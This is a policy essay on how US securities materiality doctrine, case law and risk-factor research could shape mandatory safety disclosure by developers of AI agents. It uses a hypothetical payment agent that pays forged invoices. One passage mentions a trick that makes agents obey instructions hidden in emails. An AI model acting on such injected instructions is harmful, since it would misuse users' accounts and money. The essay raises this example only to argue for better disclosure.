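# Lessons from securities materiality rules for mandatory AI agent safety disclosure

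## What does "material" mean in securities law, and why apply the idea to AI agents?

Mandatory disclosure laws make a company publish facts about itself and leave readers to act on them. The best-known American example is federal securities law, which since the 1930s has required companies that sell shares to the public to tell investors about their business, finances and risks. Whether a company must disclose a fact often depends on its *materiality*, which means, roughly, whether a sensible investor would think it important. Researchers have begun to ask whether AI companies should have to make similar disclosures to the public. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposed adding AI reporting to the existing rules for listed companies.

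The proposal matters most for AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions through software tools, with limited human involvement. Suppose the owner of a small building firm connects an agent to the firm's mailbox and bank account and tells it to pay the suppliers. The agent reads the incoming mail, picks out the invoices, checks them against orders and sends the money. Its *permissions* are the accounts, data, tools, spending and networks that it is technically able to use. In this case, they cover every message in the mailbox and any transfer the bank allows. Its *autonomy* is how far it acts without a person approving or directing each step. If the owner has to approve every payment, autonomy is low. If the agent pays anything under $10,000 by itself and the owner looks at the statement once a month, autonomy is much higher, though the agent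 can reach the same mailbox and account. The company that built and supplied the agent is the *developer*, and the building firm, which put it to use and chose the $10,000 limit, is the *deployer*.

Suppose a fraudster posing as a timber merchant sends the firm new bank details, and the agent pays $9,000 into the fraudster's account. This is an *incident*, an event in which an agent caused harm or crossed a limit set for it. If the bank's fraud filter had stopped the transfer, this would have been a *near miss*, an event in which an agent could have done either but did neither.

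The people around this agent know very different amounts about it. The developer has the test results, the complaints from other customers and the list of safeguards that are switched off by default. The owner of the building firm knows how the agent has behaved in one mailbox. The unpaid timber merchant and the customers whose letters sit in that mailbox may not know the agent exists. Some of what the developer knows would be useful to them, or to an insurer or regulator acting for them, but much of it would not. Any disclosure rule has to separate the useful information from the rest, and American courts have worked on that problem for half a century in deciding what managers must disclose to shareholders.

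### What American companies file

The Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 set up the disclosure system, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) writes the detailed rules. A company that offers shares to the public for the first time files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1. Its main part is the prospectus, which describes the company to buyers. The company then files an annual report on Form 10-K, a quarterly report on Form 10-Q, and a short notice on Form 8-K after certain events, normally within four business days. Strauss and colleagues explain that some events, such as a bankruptcy, always require an 8-K, while others require one only if the company judges them material. Cyber incidents have been in the second group since 2023.

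Regulation S-K governs the content of these documents outside the financial statements. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Optimizing the U.S. Public Company Disclosure Framework* (2026) counts more than 100 "line items" in it, spread over 300 pages: specific questions about contracts, lawsuits, executives, the workforce and so on. But the regulation gives no list of risks for the risk factors section, where a company lists its material risks. Each company decides which risks are material and how to describe them, and these sections have grown long.

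Most of the line items have no materiality condition, so a company has to answer them whether or not any investor would care. The Committee, a research body whose members come from finance, business, law and universities, says this design lets investors compare companies' answers to the same questions and prevents important information from being left out because a manager misjudged it. Securities law therefore offers two models for AI agent disclosure, a judgment about importance and a fixed questionnaire.

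Rule 10b-5, which the SEC issued under section 10(b) of the 1934 Act, prohibits a company from misstating a material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of shares, or omitting one needed to keep its other statements from being misleading. Both investors and the SEC can bring cases under the rule. Many lawsuits therefore depend on what "material" means, and courts developed the definition through lawsuits.

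### How the courts built the test

The definition comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC's voting shares and placed five nominees on its board. The board then proposed to sell all of TSC's assets to National, and the two companies sent shareholders a joint statement supporting the sale. They did not mention that National's president now chaired TSC's board, or that an investment bank had valued part of the payment well below its market price. Northway, a shareholder, sued. The appeals court ruled in its favor because it considered a fact material if a reasonable shareholder *might* consider it important.

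The Supreme Court thought "might" far too loose. If nearly anything can count as material, managers who fear lawsuits will "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information" without helping them decide. Under the stricter test the Court adopted, an omitted fact is material if it is substantially likely that a reasonable shareholder, when choosing how to vote, would think it important. Northway had to show that the fact would have carried real weight in the decision, but not that it would have changed anybody's vote. In the phrase lawyers still quote, the fact had to have "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information" that shareholders had. When importance is in doubt, the Court wanted judges to lean towards the shareholders, partly because management controls what goes into the document.

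The decision depended largely on the total mix. Shareholders had already read that National owned 34% of TSC, that half of the ten directors were its nominees, and what jobs those nominees held at National. The justices therefore could not say that the chairmanship was so obviously important that no reasonable person could disagree, and they sent the dispute back to the lower courts. They added that the statement would unquestionably have been misleading if the companies had left out the 34% stake and the five directors. Materiality thus depends on what information the reader already has. One more sentence about payments adds little if a developer has published the full list of tools its agent can use, but it gives readers new information if the developer has only ever described the agent as an "email assistant".

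Much of what people want to know about AI agents concerns events that may never happen. The leading case on the materiality of such events is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988). From September 1976, managers at Basic discussed a merger with another company, Combustion Engineering. During 1977 and 1978, Basic publicly denied three times that it was negotiating. In December 1978, its board accepted an offer of $46 a share, and people who had sold their shares in the meantime sued. Basic argued that merger talks become material only when the two sides agree in principle on price and structure.

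The justices refused to draw that line. They reasoned that such a line is easier for managers to follow but has no connection with what matters to an investor. They also rejected the argument that tentative news would only confuse people, since investors can understand that mergers often fall through. They extended the *TSC* test from voting to trading. For uncertain events, they adopted an approach that an appeals court had used in 1968, which weighs the probability of the event against its magnitude "in light of the totality of the company activity". Being bought out in a merger ends a small company's existence, so merger talks can become material early, even though most such talks come to nothing. A court judges probability from evidence such as board resolutions, instructions to bankers and actual negotiations, and magnitude from facts such as the size of the two companies. For an AI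 agent, the corresponding evidence of probability would be failed tests, warnings from staff or a run of similar complaints.

The same judgment made it practical for thousands of shareholders to sue together, without each proving that they read the denial. The Court presumed that anyone who trades at the market price relies on the public statements reflected in that price, unless the company shows otherwise. This presumption would not help the timber merchant in the example, who has no such market price to rely on.

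By custom, many accountants treated an error of less than 5% in a financial statement as immaterial. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) considers a company whose managers and auditor dismissed errors that had inflated its net income by 4%, because none exceeded 5%. SEC staff accepted the percentage only as a first step, and wrote that relying on it alone "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". A small misstatement may well be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides that the company missed analysts' forecasts, raises the managers' bonuses or conceals an unlawful transaction. According to Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* (2024), experts who looked back on the bulletin after 25 years, including its architect, Lynn Turner, thought it was still sound.

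This bulletin gives the views of staff and does not have the force of a Commission rule. It covers errors in financial statements and expressly leaves aside whether an event can matter to investors for non-financial reasons, so it does not support calling an AI accident material on ethical grounds. Its reasoning still applies to AI agents, though. A mistaken payment of $9,000 is small, but if it shows that the agent ignores the spending limits its developer advertises, it deserves far more attention than the amount suggests.

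The case nearest to AI incidents is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011), because it concerns early, patchy reports that a product was hurting people. Matrixx sold Zicam, a cold remedy that brought in about 70% of its sales, according to the investors who sued. From 1999 onwards, doctors told the company about patients who had lost their sense of smell after using Zicam. By September 2003, one researcher had seen ten such patients and was about to present the findings at a medical meeting. Matrixx wrote to him that he did not have permission to use its name or its products' names, and he removed the name Zicam from his poster. The next month, two users sued. Meanwhile, the company told investors that Zicam was "poised for growth" and forecast that revenue would rise by more than 50%, later raising the forecast to 80%. A quarterly report warned that product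 liability claims could seriously harm the company but did not mention that users had already sued. When a news agency reported that the Food and Drug Administration was looking into the complaints, the shares fell from $13.55 to $11.97.

Matrixx argued that the reports were too few to be statistically significant and so could not be material. The Court rejected this as another bright-line rule. Doctors and regulators act on weaker evidence, as the New York Times reported in its account of the ruling, and investors may reasonably do the same. But the justices did not want companies to publish every complaint. American regulators logged nearly 500,000 reports of possible drug side effects in 2009 alone, according to the opinion, as quoted in Reichertz's *A MATRIXX Revolution, Part II*. Investors must show "something more" than the existence of reports, a phrase from the opinion that Brecher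 highlights in *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano*. The Zicam case clearly had this, since several doctors had described the same injury, older studies pointed to zinc as a cause, and the whole company depended on the product.

The ruling only allowed the investors' case to proceed, assuming their allegations were true, but it suggests a workable way to think about agents. A developer with millions of users will receive odd reports every day, and a single garbled payment reveals little. Several credible reports of the same failure in the main product, with a plausible mechanism, may be material long before anyone can calculate a failure rate.

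Unlike these rulings, which concern companies' statements, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024) dealt with a company's silence. A Macquarie subsidiary rented out storage tanks, and investors alleged that much of its business was storing a heavy fuel oil with a sulphur content of about 3%. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency capped the sulphur in ships' fuel at 0.5% from 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were contracting for less storage, and its share price fell by about 41%. Moab Partners, an investor, sued, citing Item 303 of Regulation S-K, which requires companies to describe known trends that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on their revenue.

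The justices held unanimously that a breach of Item 303 does not by itself give investors a claim under Rule 10b-5(b). That part of the rule covers lies and half-truths but not pure silence, even where another rule required the company to speak. In the Court's example, a child who ate a whole cake tells a half-truth if he tells his parents he had dessert, but not if he says nothing. Companies are still liable under Section 11 of the 1933 Act for leaving required facts out of a registration statement, and the SEC can still punish breaches of its own rules.

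As a result, an AI developer that announces that its agent always asks before spending money, when its own tests show otherwise, risks a lawsuit from its shareholders, while a developer that publishes nothing on the subject is much safer from one. Private lawsuits over misleading statements will therefore not make developers disclose facts they prefer to withhold, so a disclosure duty for agents would need its own penalty for failing to disclose.

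### The same failure at two companies

The effect of the balancing in *Basic* is easiest to see in numbers. Suppose an agent has a flaw with a 2% chance, over the coming year, of causing a failure that costs its developer $5 billion in damages, refunds and fines. The expected loss is $100 million. Now suppose two developers, one worth $1.75 trillion and the other worth $2 billion, each sell an agent with this flaw.

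| | Developer worth $1.75 trillion | Developer worth $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss of $100 million, as a share of the company's value | 0.006% | 5% |
| Full loss of $5 billion, as a share of the company's value | 0.29% | 250% |

The failure would bankrupt the small developer, and a buyer of its shares would surely want to know about a 2% chance of that. For the large developer, even a loss that was certain to happen would reduce its value by less than a third of one per cent, which is less than many share prices move on an ordinary day.

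Courts do not apply this formula. In *Basic*, the U.S. Supreme Court spoke of balancing rather than multiplying, and endorsed advice against confining materiality to "a rigid formula". If the large developer earns most of its money from agents, a public failure could drive customers away and lose it many times the damages, much as the reports about Zicam threatened 70% of Matrixx's sales. A careful lawyer would also look beyond the 0.29% to whether the failure showed that managers had misled investors about safety or that the company was breaking the law. These considerations can make a small loss material at a large company, but a richer developer's agents can still do more harm before the harm is large enough to matter to its shareholders.

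In a smaller but nastier case, the agent empties the savings accounts of 400 families, who lose $50,000 each, or $20 million in total. The families lose the same amount whichever company developed the agent, but that amount is 1% of the small developer's value and about 0.001% of the large one's. Materiality would be arguable at the small developer. The large one could reasonably conclude that its investors do not need to know, unless the episode points to a wider problem.

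The small developer's shareholders can lose at most the $2 billion their shares are worth. If the failure does $5 billion of damage, then, insurance aside, about $3 billion of it falls on people the bankrupt company cannot pay. So even when a failure is clearly material to investors, the investors' test counts only the damage that reaches them.

### Material to whom?

The cases describe *financial materiality*, which requires a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider the information important. The obvious alternative is *impact materiality*, which depends on whether an activity seriously affects other people, even if it costs the company nothing. The effect on the 400 families easily passes this second test, whatever the developer is worth. A rule of *double materiality* requires disclosure of anything that passes either test. The European Union adopted that approach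 in its 2022 directive on corporate sustainability reporting, which requires large companies to report both how social and environmental matters affect their business and how their business affects people and the environment.

Impact materiality fits agents better, but it is harder to apply. Investors have fairly well-defined interests. They want returns and can lose only what they put in, and share prices give at least a rough check on what they found important. An agent may affect its users, the people they correspond with, rival firms and strangers, who will not agree on what counts as serious. If the test were vague and carried penalties, developers would also publish so much that readers could not find what matters, which is the problem that worried the U.S. Supreme Court in *TSC*.

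That worry now dominates the American debate. In January 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, ordered a full review of Regulation S-K to cut immaterial disclosure. In *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, he quoted the avalanche passage from *TSC* and compared the regulation's growth to a gym locker becoming an AI data center. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation wants to go further and let companies omit any line item that is immaterial to them, but it would keep the standard format because investors find comparable documents easier to use. Both approaches leave little room for disclosing facts that matter mainly to people who own no shares.

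Strauss and colleagues argue the other way, but keep the financial test. They want the SEC to specify which AI events are material, such as systematic model failures, major outages, and errors that require a company to compensate many customers. They would judge importance by the effects on a company's operations, customers or financial results, and they reject triggers based on a model's abstract capabilities. A great advantage of this approach is that courts and companies already know how to argue about it. It would cover a failure that affected thousands of paying customers. It would probably exclude near misses, which by definition have had no such effect, and it might well exclude the case of the timber merchant, who is nobody's customer in that example.

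Another gap in securities law is that only companies with publicly traded shares or a great many shareholders must file regular reports. Until 2012, a private company had to register once it had 500 shareholders of record. Congress then raised the threshold to 2,000, or 500 who do not count as wealthy or professional investors. Strauss and colleagues point out that an investment fund that pools money from many people counts as a single holder. When they wrote in October 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were both outside the reporting system, though still subject to the rules against fraud. This gap matters for AI agents because the harm they can do, such as emptying a bank account, does not depend on whether the developer's shares are publicly traded.

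A legislature could use the materiality test without routing agent disclosure through the SEC. The test specifies a reader, a decision the reader faces, a threshold of likelihood, and what the reader already knows, and each of these can be changed. The Supreme Court has already changed the reader and the decision, from a shareholder deciding how to vote to an investor deciding whether to sell. A rule for agents could use a deployer deciding whether to let the agent make payments without approval, or a regulator deciding whether to open an inquiry. The choice of reader matters because the rate at which the agent pays forged invoices is highly material to the building firm's owner but may be immaterial to a shareholder in a $1.75 trillion company.

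### What disclosure is supposed to achieve

Which reader to choose depends on the rule's purpose, and people who favour disclosure usually want it to do several things at once. The most obvious is to inform customers, as when the owner of the building firm learns that the agent sometimes pays forged invoices and lowers its limit from $10,000 to $500. Disclosure may also change the developer's behaviour. A developer that has to publish how many forged invoices its agent paid last year has a reason to fix the flaw before the figure comes out, even if no customer ever opens the document. Disclosure can also help others act. An insurer can use it to price cover for payment errors, a researcher can compare ten agents, and a regulator can notice the same fault in four products from different suppliers.

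Strauss and colleagues rely on all of these. They argue that the materiality standard makes private knowledge public, that markets for audit, insurance and research grow up around it, and that investors then reward sound AI governance with cheaper capital. They reason by analogy from securities markets, and nobody has yet measured the effect for AI. By their count, almost all the 8-K filings that mention AI concern commercial deals.

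Each purpose needs its own evidence, since a rule can serve one and fail at another. A fall in a company's share price after a disclosure shows that investors learned something, but not that fewer people were hurt the following year. Generic warnings inform nobody, yet compiling them may lead a manager to look at a control that no one had checked. A confidential report to a regulator may get a dangerous product withdrawn even though customers learn nothing from it.

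The purposes also require different documents. A shareholder wants a short account of what could cost money, while a safety researcher wants counts of incidents and near misses in the same format from every developer. Most of these events are trivial individually, but patterns appear only across many of them. The justices in *TSC* were thinking of someone reading a proxy statement, who would be overwhelmed by half a million reports, but drug regulators deliberately collect that many.

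## Did mandated risk factors inform investors or turn into boilerplate?

The risk factors section of American companies' annual reports is the nearest precedent for asking AI developers to describe their own risks, because it leaves so much to the company's judgment. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the formal requirement dates to 1982, when it applied only to companies offering securities for sale. In 2005 the SEC extended it to annual and quarterly reports.

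Atkins was an SEC commissioner at the time and supported the change. In a February 2026 speech, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, he recalled that he and his colleagues expected two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night". The section is now, on average, one of the longest in the annual report. Critics dismiss much of it as boilerplate, generic text that would be as true of most other companies and changes little from year to year.

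In 2020 the SEC tried to curb long, generic risk factor sections. It required companies to report material risks instead of the "most significant" ones. It discouraged them from listing risks that could apply to any company, and required those that still did to put them at the end under the heading "General Risk Factors". Companies whose section ran past 15 pages also had to add a summary of no more than two pages at the front.

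In *SEC Risk Factors Disclosure Analysis*, Kingsley, Solomon and Jaconi followed 440 large American companies in the S&P 500 index through their next three annual reports.

| | Before the change | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pages of risk factors | about 12 | about 13 | about 13.5 | about 13.5 |
| Average number of risk factors | just over 31 | just over 31 | just under 31.5 | just over 31.5 |
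| Companies with a summary | – | 22% | 24% | 24% |

The sections kept growing after that, to an average of nearly 14 pages by 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* (2026). Some companies may have cut their text to get under 15 pages, but Atkins says many more kept the long version and added a summary. The SEC meant the "General Risk Factors" heading to discourage generic risks, but about a third of the 440 used it, which gave those risks a regular place in the document.

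The threshold was part of the problem because it was above the average length. About three quarters of these companies therefore had nothing new to do, and the rest could go on as before if they added two pages. The amendment may not have caused the growth, though. Kingsley and colleagues attribute some of it to new risk factors about COVID and climate change, which companies would probably have added under any rule.

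### Did anyone learn anything from the text?

A long risk factor section can still be informative, since a large company may really face 31 material risks. Accounting researchers have tested whether these sections are informative by turning the text into numbers and comparing those numbers with what happened to each company's shares.

Early studies suggested that risk disclosures were informative. Campbell and colleagues, in *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings* (2014), found that companies facing greater risk disclosed more risk factors and gave more space to the kinds of risk they actually faced. Companies with heavy debts, for example, wrote more about debt. The researchers measured disclosure by counting words from a prepared dictionary of risk terms. Companies that used more of these words later had more volatile shares, even after controlling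 for earlier volatility. Kravet and Muslu (2013) counted sentences containing words of uncertainty anywhere in the annual report. When the count rose from one year to the next, trading was unusually heavy in the three days around the filing, and the share price was more volatile afterwards.

These two studies measure how much a company wrote about risk. They are good evidence that the text was not random, but a reader could get the same signal from a page count. In *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, which also summarizes both studies, Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) asked whether it matters how precisely a company writes. They used software to count the names of people, places and organizations in the risk factors section, along with percentages, dollar amounts, times and dates, and divided the total by the number of words. "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply"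 scores well, while "One of our geographic segments relies heavily on one supplier" scores zero. As a check, they asked accounting students to rate how specific 95 extracts were. The students' ratings had a correlation of 0.51 with the software's scores, which is decent agreement for a crude count.

They then applied the measure to annual reports filed from 2006 to 2011. The more specific the risk factors, the further the share price moved in the three days around the filing. They measured only the size of the move, because a precise account of a risk can reassure investors or alarm them. Companies that write precisely might also differ from others in some other way that moves their shares. To test this, Hope and colleagues matched the text filed in 2006 to share prices from 2001 to 2004, before companies had to publish risk factors in annual reports. The relationship disappeared, which makes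 it more likely that the text itself affected share prices.

They found a similar pattern among professional analysts. Since 2007 the bank Morgan Stanley has required its analysts to publish an optimistic and a pessimistic valuation of each company alongside their main one. A wide gap between the two means the analyst expects the price to be hard to predict. The gap reliably predicted how far the price would be from the main valuation a year later, but only for companies with highly specific risk factors.

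Hope and colleagues found that companies that spent heavily on research, relative to their assets, wrote less specific risk factors. They used research spending as a sign of how much a company could lose by telling competitors about its business. They found a link between specific text and share prices only among companies that spent little on research. AI developers are among the most research-heavy companies. If this pattern holds for them, a rule that lets developers choose how much detail to give will probably get the least detail from the companies whose agents are newest.

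Later evidence is less favourable to the rule. Beatty, Cheng and Zhang (2019), cited in *Is Cybersecurity Risk Factor Disclosure Informative?* (Chen, Henry and Jiang, 2022), concluded that risk factors reflected companies' economic risks less well after the financial crisis of 2007–2009. They also found that share prices responded less to unexpected risk disclosures in later years, according to *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018). This need not contradict the earlier studies, because a warning is informative when mainly the companies in danger include it and becomes less so as other companies add it.

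### Cyber risk as a test case

Researchers can test cyber risk warnings more precisely because they can check them against a list of later breaches. In 2011, SEC staff told companies that their existing duty to disclose significant risks covered cyber risks, and many companies responded by adding a cyber risk factor.

Li, No and Wang (2018) found that companies that disclosed more about cyber risk were more likely to report a breach later, so the disclosures were informative. *How informative are cybersecurity risk disclosures?* (Adams and Moore, 2025), a study of companies hit by ransomware, reports that this link weakened after the 2011 guidance. The guidance is a plausible explanation but may not be the whole one, because attackers and breach reporting also changed in these years. By 2023, all 440 companies that Kingsley and colleagues studied had at least one risk factor about cybersecurity,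 and over 80% had several, so an investor can no longer learn anything from the mere fact that a company mentions the subject.

Disclosures written after a breach are more revealing, because managers then have new information. Chen and colleagues compared 279 annual reports that followed a data breach with 279 from similar companies that had not had one. Both groups wrote more about cyber risk than the year before, but the breached companies added more. Severe breaches accounted for the whole difference. The researchers judged severity by the type and amount of data lost, the source of the breach and whether the hackers used the data. Companies added still more when the press had covered their security problems.

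Investors expected breached companies to expand their cybersecurity risk disclosures, and share prices did not react noticeably when they did. Prices fell when a breached company cut its disclosure, whether or not the breach was severe. This suggests that at least some investors were comparing each year's risk factor section with the previous year's.

The result depends on how one counts. An earlier study by Hilary and colleagues (2016) found no significant increase in disclosure after breaches, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its short list of search terms. More importantly, these studies measure the quantity of text, which a company can increase after a serious breach by adding general remarks about the growing sophistication of hackers. According to Adams and Moore, Peng and Li (2022) found that companies attacked between 2013 and 2016 also wrote more afterwards, but saw no evidence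 that the quality of the text changed.

Securities filings also leave out most ransomware victims. Adams and Moore started with a database of 946 ransomware incidents from 2018–2021. After they removed duplicates and organizations not subject to the disclosure rules, such as charities, private companies and foreign companies, 61 companies remained.

### Why long and vague text pays

The threat of shareholder lawsuits best explains why managers keep writing generic risk factors, even if specific ones serve investors better. Suppose a company forecasts 30% growth, misses the forecast, and loses half its share price. Shareholders sue, claiming the forecast misled them. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, a judge will usually dismiss the claim early, without examining what the managers believed, if "meaningful cautionary statements" accompanied the forecast. This spares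 the company the expense of opening its files to the other side. *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005* (Huang, Shen and Zang, 2018) points out that the risk factor section may count as such cautionary language. Since 2005, the same pages have therefore had to both inform shareholders and protect the company from their lawsuits.

Judges read the risk factor section after the damage, when everyone knows which risk came true. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* covers more than 500 rulings from 1996 to 2015 on requests to dismiss lawsuits over these warnings. Judges who found the warnings inadequate most often did so because the company had left out a material risk, while those who found them adequate most often did so simply because the company had warned that results might differ. A broad warning does better under this test because it covers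 more of what could have gone wrong.

Extra warnings are also cheap. Suppose one more paragraph costs $2,000 in lawyers' time and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of defeating a $50 million claim. It is worth $5,000 to the company, so the lawyer adds it. The same calculation justifies the next paragraph and the one after that, without limit. The main burden is the extra reading time, which falls on readers rather than the company.

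Finally, companies copy one another's risk factors. In a case against the storage company Fusion-io, the court approved warnings because they were "virtually identical" to language that an appeals court had accepted. A director at one of the four largest accounting firms told the researchers that his firm keeps a database of clients' risk factors, together with the SEC's comments on them, and uses it to help other clients write theirs. SEC staff probably encourage copying without meaning to. They review companies by industry, so a section that resembles those of similar companies attracts little attention.

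The researchers tested the explanation on two sets of filings. In 144 lawsuits from 2006 to 2015, covering 231 annual reports, judges were less likely to find risk factors inadequate when the disclosures were longer and less specific. For the SEC, the researchers used 33,725 company-years. In 1,607 of these, SEC staff had sent the company a letter criticizing its risk factors. A company was less likely to get a letter the more its phrases matched those standard in its industry. The researchers also read 200 of these letters. The staff most often complained about a lack of specificity, as official policy would suggest, but 57 letters asked for another risk factor and only 7 asked the company to remove one.

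These are correlations, and the lawsuit sample includes only companies that investors had already sued. Vague text does not always protect a company from lawsuits. Hope and colleagues note that investors sued the furniture retailer Wayfair in 2015 because its discussion of competition did not name its rival Overstock. Chen and colleagues tested whether companies wrote more after a breach because they feared lawsuits, and concluded that this was not a dominant reason. I therefore would not treat lawsuits as the only cause.

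 Fear of lawsuits explains the great bulk of standing text better than it explains what companies add after a bad year.

### When "could" has already happened

A risk warning can mislead readers about what has already happened. If a company writes that hackers "could" break into its systems, most readers will assume that no serious break-in has happened yet. If one happened last month, the warning is true but leaves them with a false belief. Rule 10b-5 covers this kind of half-truth. Matrixx's warning was similar: it mentioned possible product liability claims when users had already sued.

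The omission matters because a past event is often the best evidence of how likely the next one is, and probability is one of the two factors in the *Basic* balancing test. A company that reprints last year's boilerplate can easily make this mistake, because the paragraph will still read "could" unless someone checks whether the event has already happened.

Investors can infer little from cyber risk factors. Of the 440 companies that Kingsley and colleagues examined, 179 stated that they had not had a material cyber incident, and 47 described specific incidents, though the companies expressly called only four of those incidents material. More than half did not disclose whether they had had a material incident. When one of these companies warns that an incident "could" happen, an investor cannot tell whether a material one already has.

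Companies reasonably object to attaching a history of every trivial event to every warning, and materiality should protect them from having to. Nasdaq, the stock exchange company, has asked for more. It wants the SEC to write into Regulation S-K that risk factors are only forward-looking, which could curb lawsuits over risks that have since materialized, Bloomberg Government reports. This would make it safer for companies to say that something "could" happen, but it would make the warning less useful to readers. The damage would be greatest for AI agents. "Our agents may take actions that users did not authorize" means something quite different when the developer has 300 cases in its logs than when it has never seen this happen.

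### Would Atkins's remedies work?

In his February 2026 speech, Atkins offered two ideas, based on different views of what risk factors are for. If they are meant to inform investors, the SEC or the companies themselves could keep a shared list of risks that apply to nearly everyone, such as new laws, geopolitical trouble and natural disasters. A company would refer to the list and write only about its own particular risks. If risk factors are mainly a legal defence, the SEC could create a safe harbour so that companies would no longer be liable under some or all of the anti-fraud rules for failing to disclose "impacts from publicized events that are reasonably likely to affect most companies".

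The shared list would remove some repetition, but companies would still have an incentive to include generic risks for legal protection. A lawyer will drop the company's own paragraph on earthquakes only if citing the list gives the same protection in court, and nobody will know whether it does until judges rule on it. Until then, the cautious course is to cite the list and keep the paragraph, much as companies kept their long risk factor sections and added summaries in 2020.

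The safe harbour targets the problem better because it lowers the penalty for leaving something out. Jasmine Wang, who teaches commerce at the University of Virginia, told Bloomberg Government that changes to disclosure and to litigation have to go together, and the evidence from the courts supports her. But the safe harbour would probably remove only a few pages. Companies that used the "General Risk Factors" heading put just under five risks there on average, out of about 31. For the other 26 or so, a company could still be judged in hindsight for an omission, and including the risk would still be an easy way to protect itself.

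Its wording also creates a new problem by letting a company leave out the *impact* of a widely shared event, which is often the part worth reading. Norges Bank Investment Management, which invests Norway's oil fund, told the SEC that when a risk is common to many industries, investors most need to know how a particular company is exposed and what it plans to do. Suppose researchers publish a trick that makes most AI agents obey instructions hidden in an email. The trick is widely known and affects most companies that use agents. Under a broadly drafted safe harbour, a developer whose agent obeys such instructions twice as often as its rivals' agents might not have to mention it.

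In May 2026 the SEC proposed to extend the lighter rules for small and newly listed companies to every company except the largest. Foley & Lardner's *SEC Proposes Reforms to Filer Status Categories and Expanded Disclosure Accommodations* explains that companies under the lighter rules would not have to include risk factors in annual or quarterly reports, while the largest would still have to. To count as one of the largest, a company would need at least $2 billion of shares held by outsiders for two years running and at least five years as a reporting company. The SEC estimates that about 81% of companies would get the lighter rules, but that they account for only 6.5% of the value of shares held by outsiders.

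Despite that low figure, some very large companies would be exempt. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, objected in a letter to the SEC that the five-year condition would exempt GE Vernova, an energy company with $144 billion of shares held by outside investors, because it separated from General Electric too recently. An AI developer of any size could likewise omit risk factors from its periodic reports for its first five years as a public company. Many exempt companies would perhaps keep including them for the legal protection, but what remained would then be the text written for judges, which is the least useful part.

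### What informative text looks like

Suppose a developer of payment agents can choose between two sentences for its annual report. One is "Our AI agents may take actions that users did not intend, which could harm our reputation and results." The other is "In 2026 our payment agent sent money to forged accounts 212 times, and customers lost $1.9 million."

On the measure that Hope and colleagues used, the first sentence scores zero. The second scores about 12%, because it has two specific items, the year and the dollar amount, in 17 words. The figure of 212 doesn't raise the score, because the software counts percentages and amounts of money but not plain counts. Yet it may well be the most useful number in the sentence for someone deciding whether to let the agent pay bills. The measure is therefore useful for comparing thousands of filings, but it is a poor way to judge a single filing.

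Simpler checks work better on a single document. Any rival could publish the first sentence as its own, and the developer could repeat it next year whatever happened in between. The second sentence would be false for almost any other company, and the developer would have to change it next year. It also puts a past event in the past tense. Most importantly, someone with access to the payment records can check whether the second sentence is true, whereas no event could prove the first one wrong.

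Detail can mislead too. *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures Jointly Affect Investor Judgments* reports experiments in which people became more willing to invest when a company described the causes of a risk specifically, because the risk then felt more knowable, and less willing when it described the consequences specifically. A developer could therefore write a precise, reassuring page on how forgers fool its agent and remain vague about what customers lost. It could also report the 212 forged accounts in a good year and switch to another figure in a bad one. A fixed question, such as how many payments went to the wrong account and how much money customers lost, removes this choice and lets readers compare the answer with last year's and with a competitor's.

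## What did the 2023 cyber-incident rule achieve?

In July 2023 the SEC replaced its advice on cyber risk with fixed duties. A listed company now has to publish a notice within days of deciding that a cyber incident is material, and explain every year how it manages cyber risk. SEC staff had told companies since 2011 that existing rules already covered cyber risk, but the SEC (2023) wrote that companies were probably still underreporting incidents and that filings varied widely in how precisely they described the cause, scope and impact. The rule is a useful precedent for AI agents because it combines reports of single events with a *standing disclosure*, a regularly updated description of a system or company.

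### From discovery to filing

Suppose a payroll software company finds an intruder in its systems on Monday, March 2, 2026. It must decide "without unreasonable delay" whether the incident is material, using the test from *TSC*, *Basic* and *Matrixx*, but it does not have to publish anything yet. Over the next ten days, its investigators establish that the intruder copied the bank details of 300,000 people, and on Thursday, March 12, managers decide that a reasonable investor would consider this important. That decision is the *trigger*, the condition that starts a duty to report. The company then has four business days to file an Item 1.05 report, named after a section of Form 8-K. The report is due on Wednesday, March 18, 16 days after the discovery.

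The SEC's deadline runs from a company's decision that an incident is material, so a company that postpones the decision also postpones the report. The ban on unreasonable delay is the main protection against this, but outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company has complied. The SEC had proposed that companies disclose when they discovered the incident, but the final rule requires them to describe only the "material aspects" of its timing. A deadline that ran from discovery would be easier to enforce, but many companies would have to report before they knew what had happened.

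The report must also cover the material aspects of the incident's nature and scope, and its actual or reasonably likely impact on the company. The company can leave out technical details that would hamper its response. If the company does not yet know a required detail, such as how many records the intruder took, it must amend the report once it finds out.

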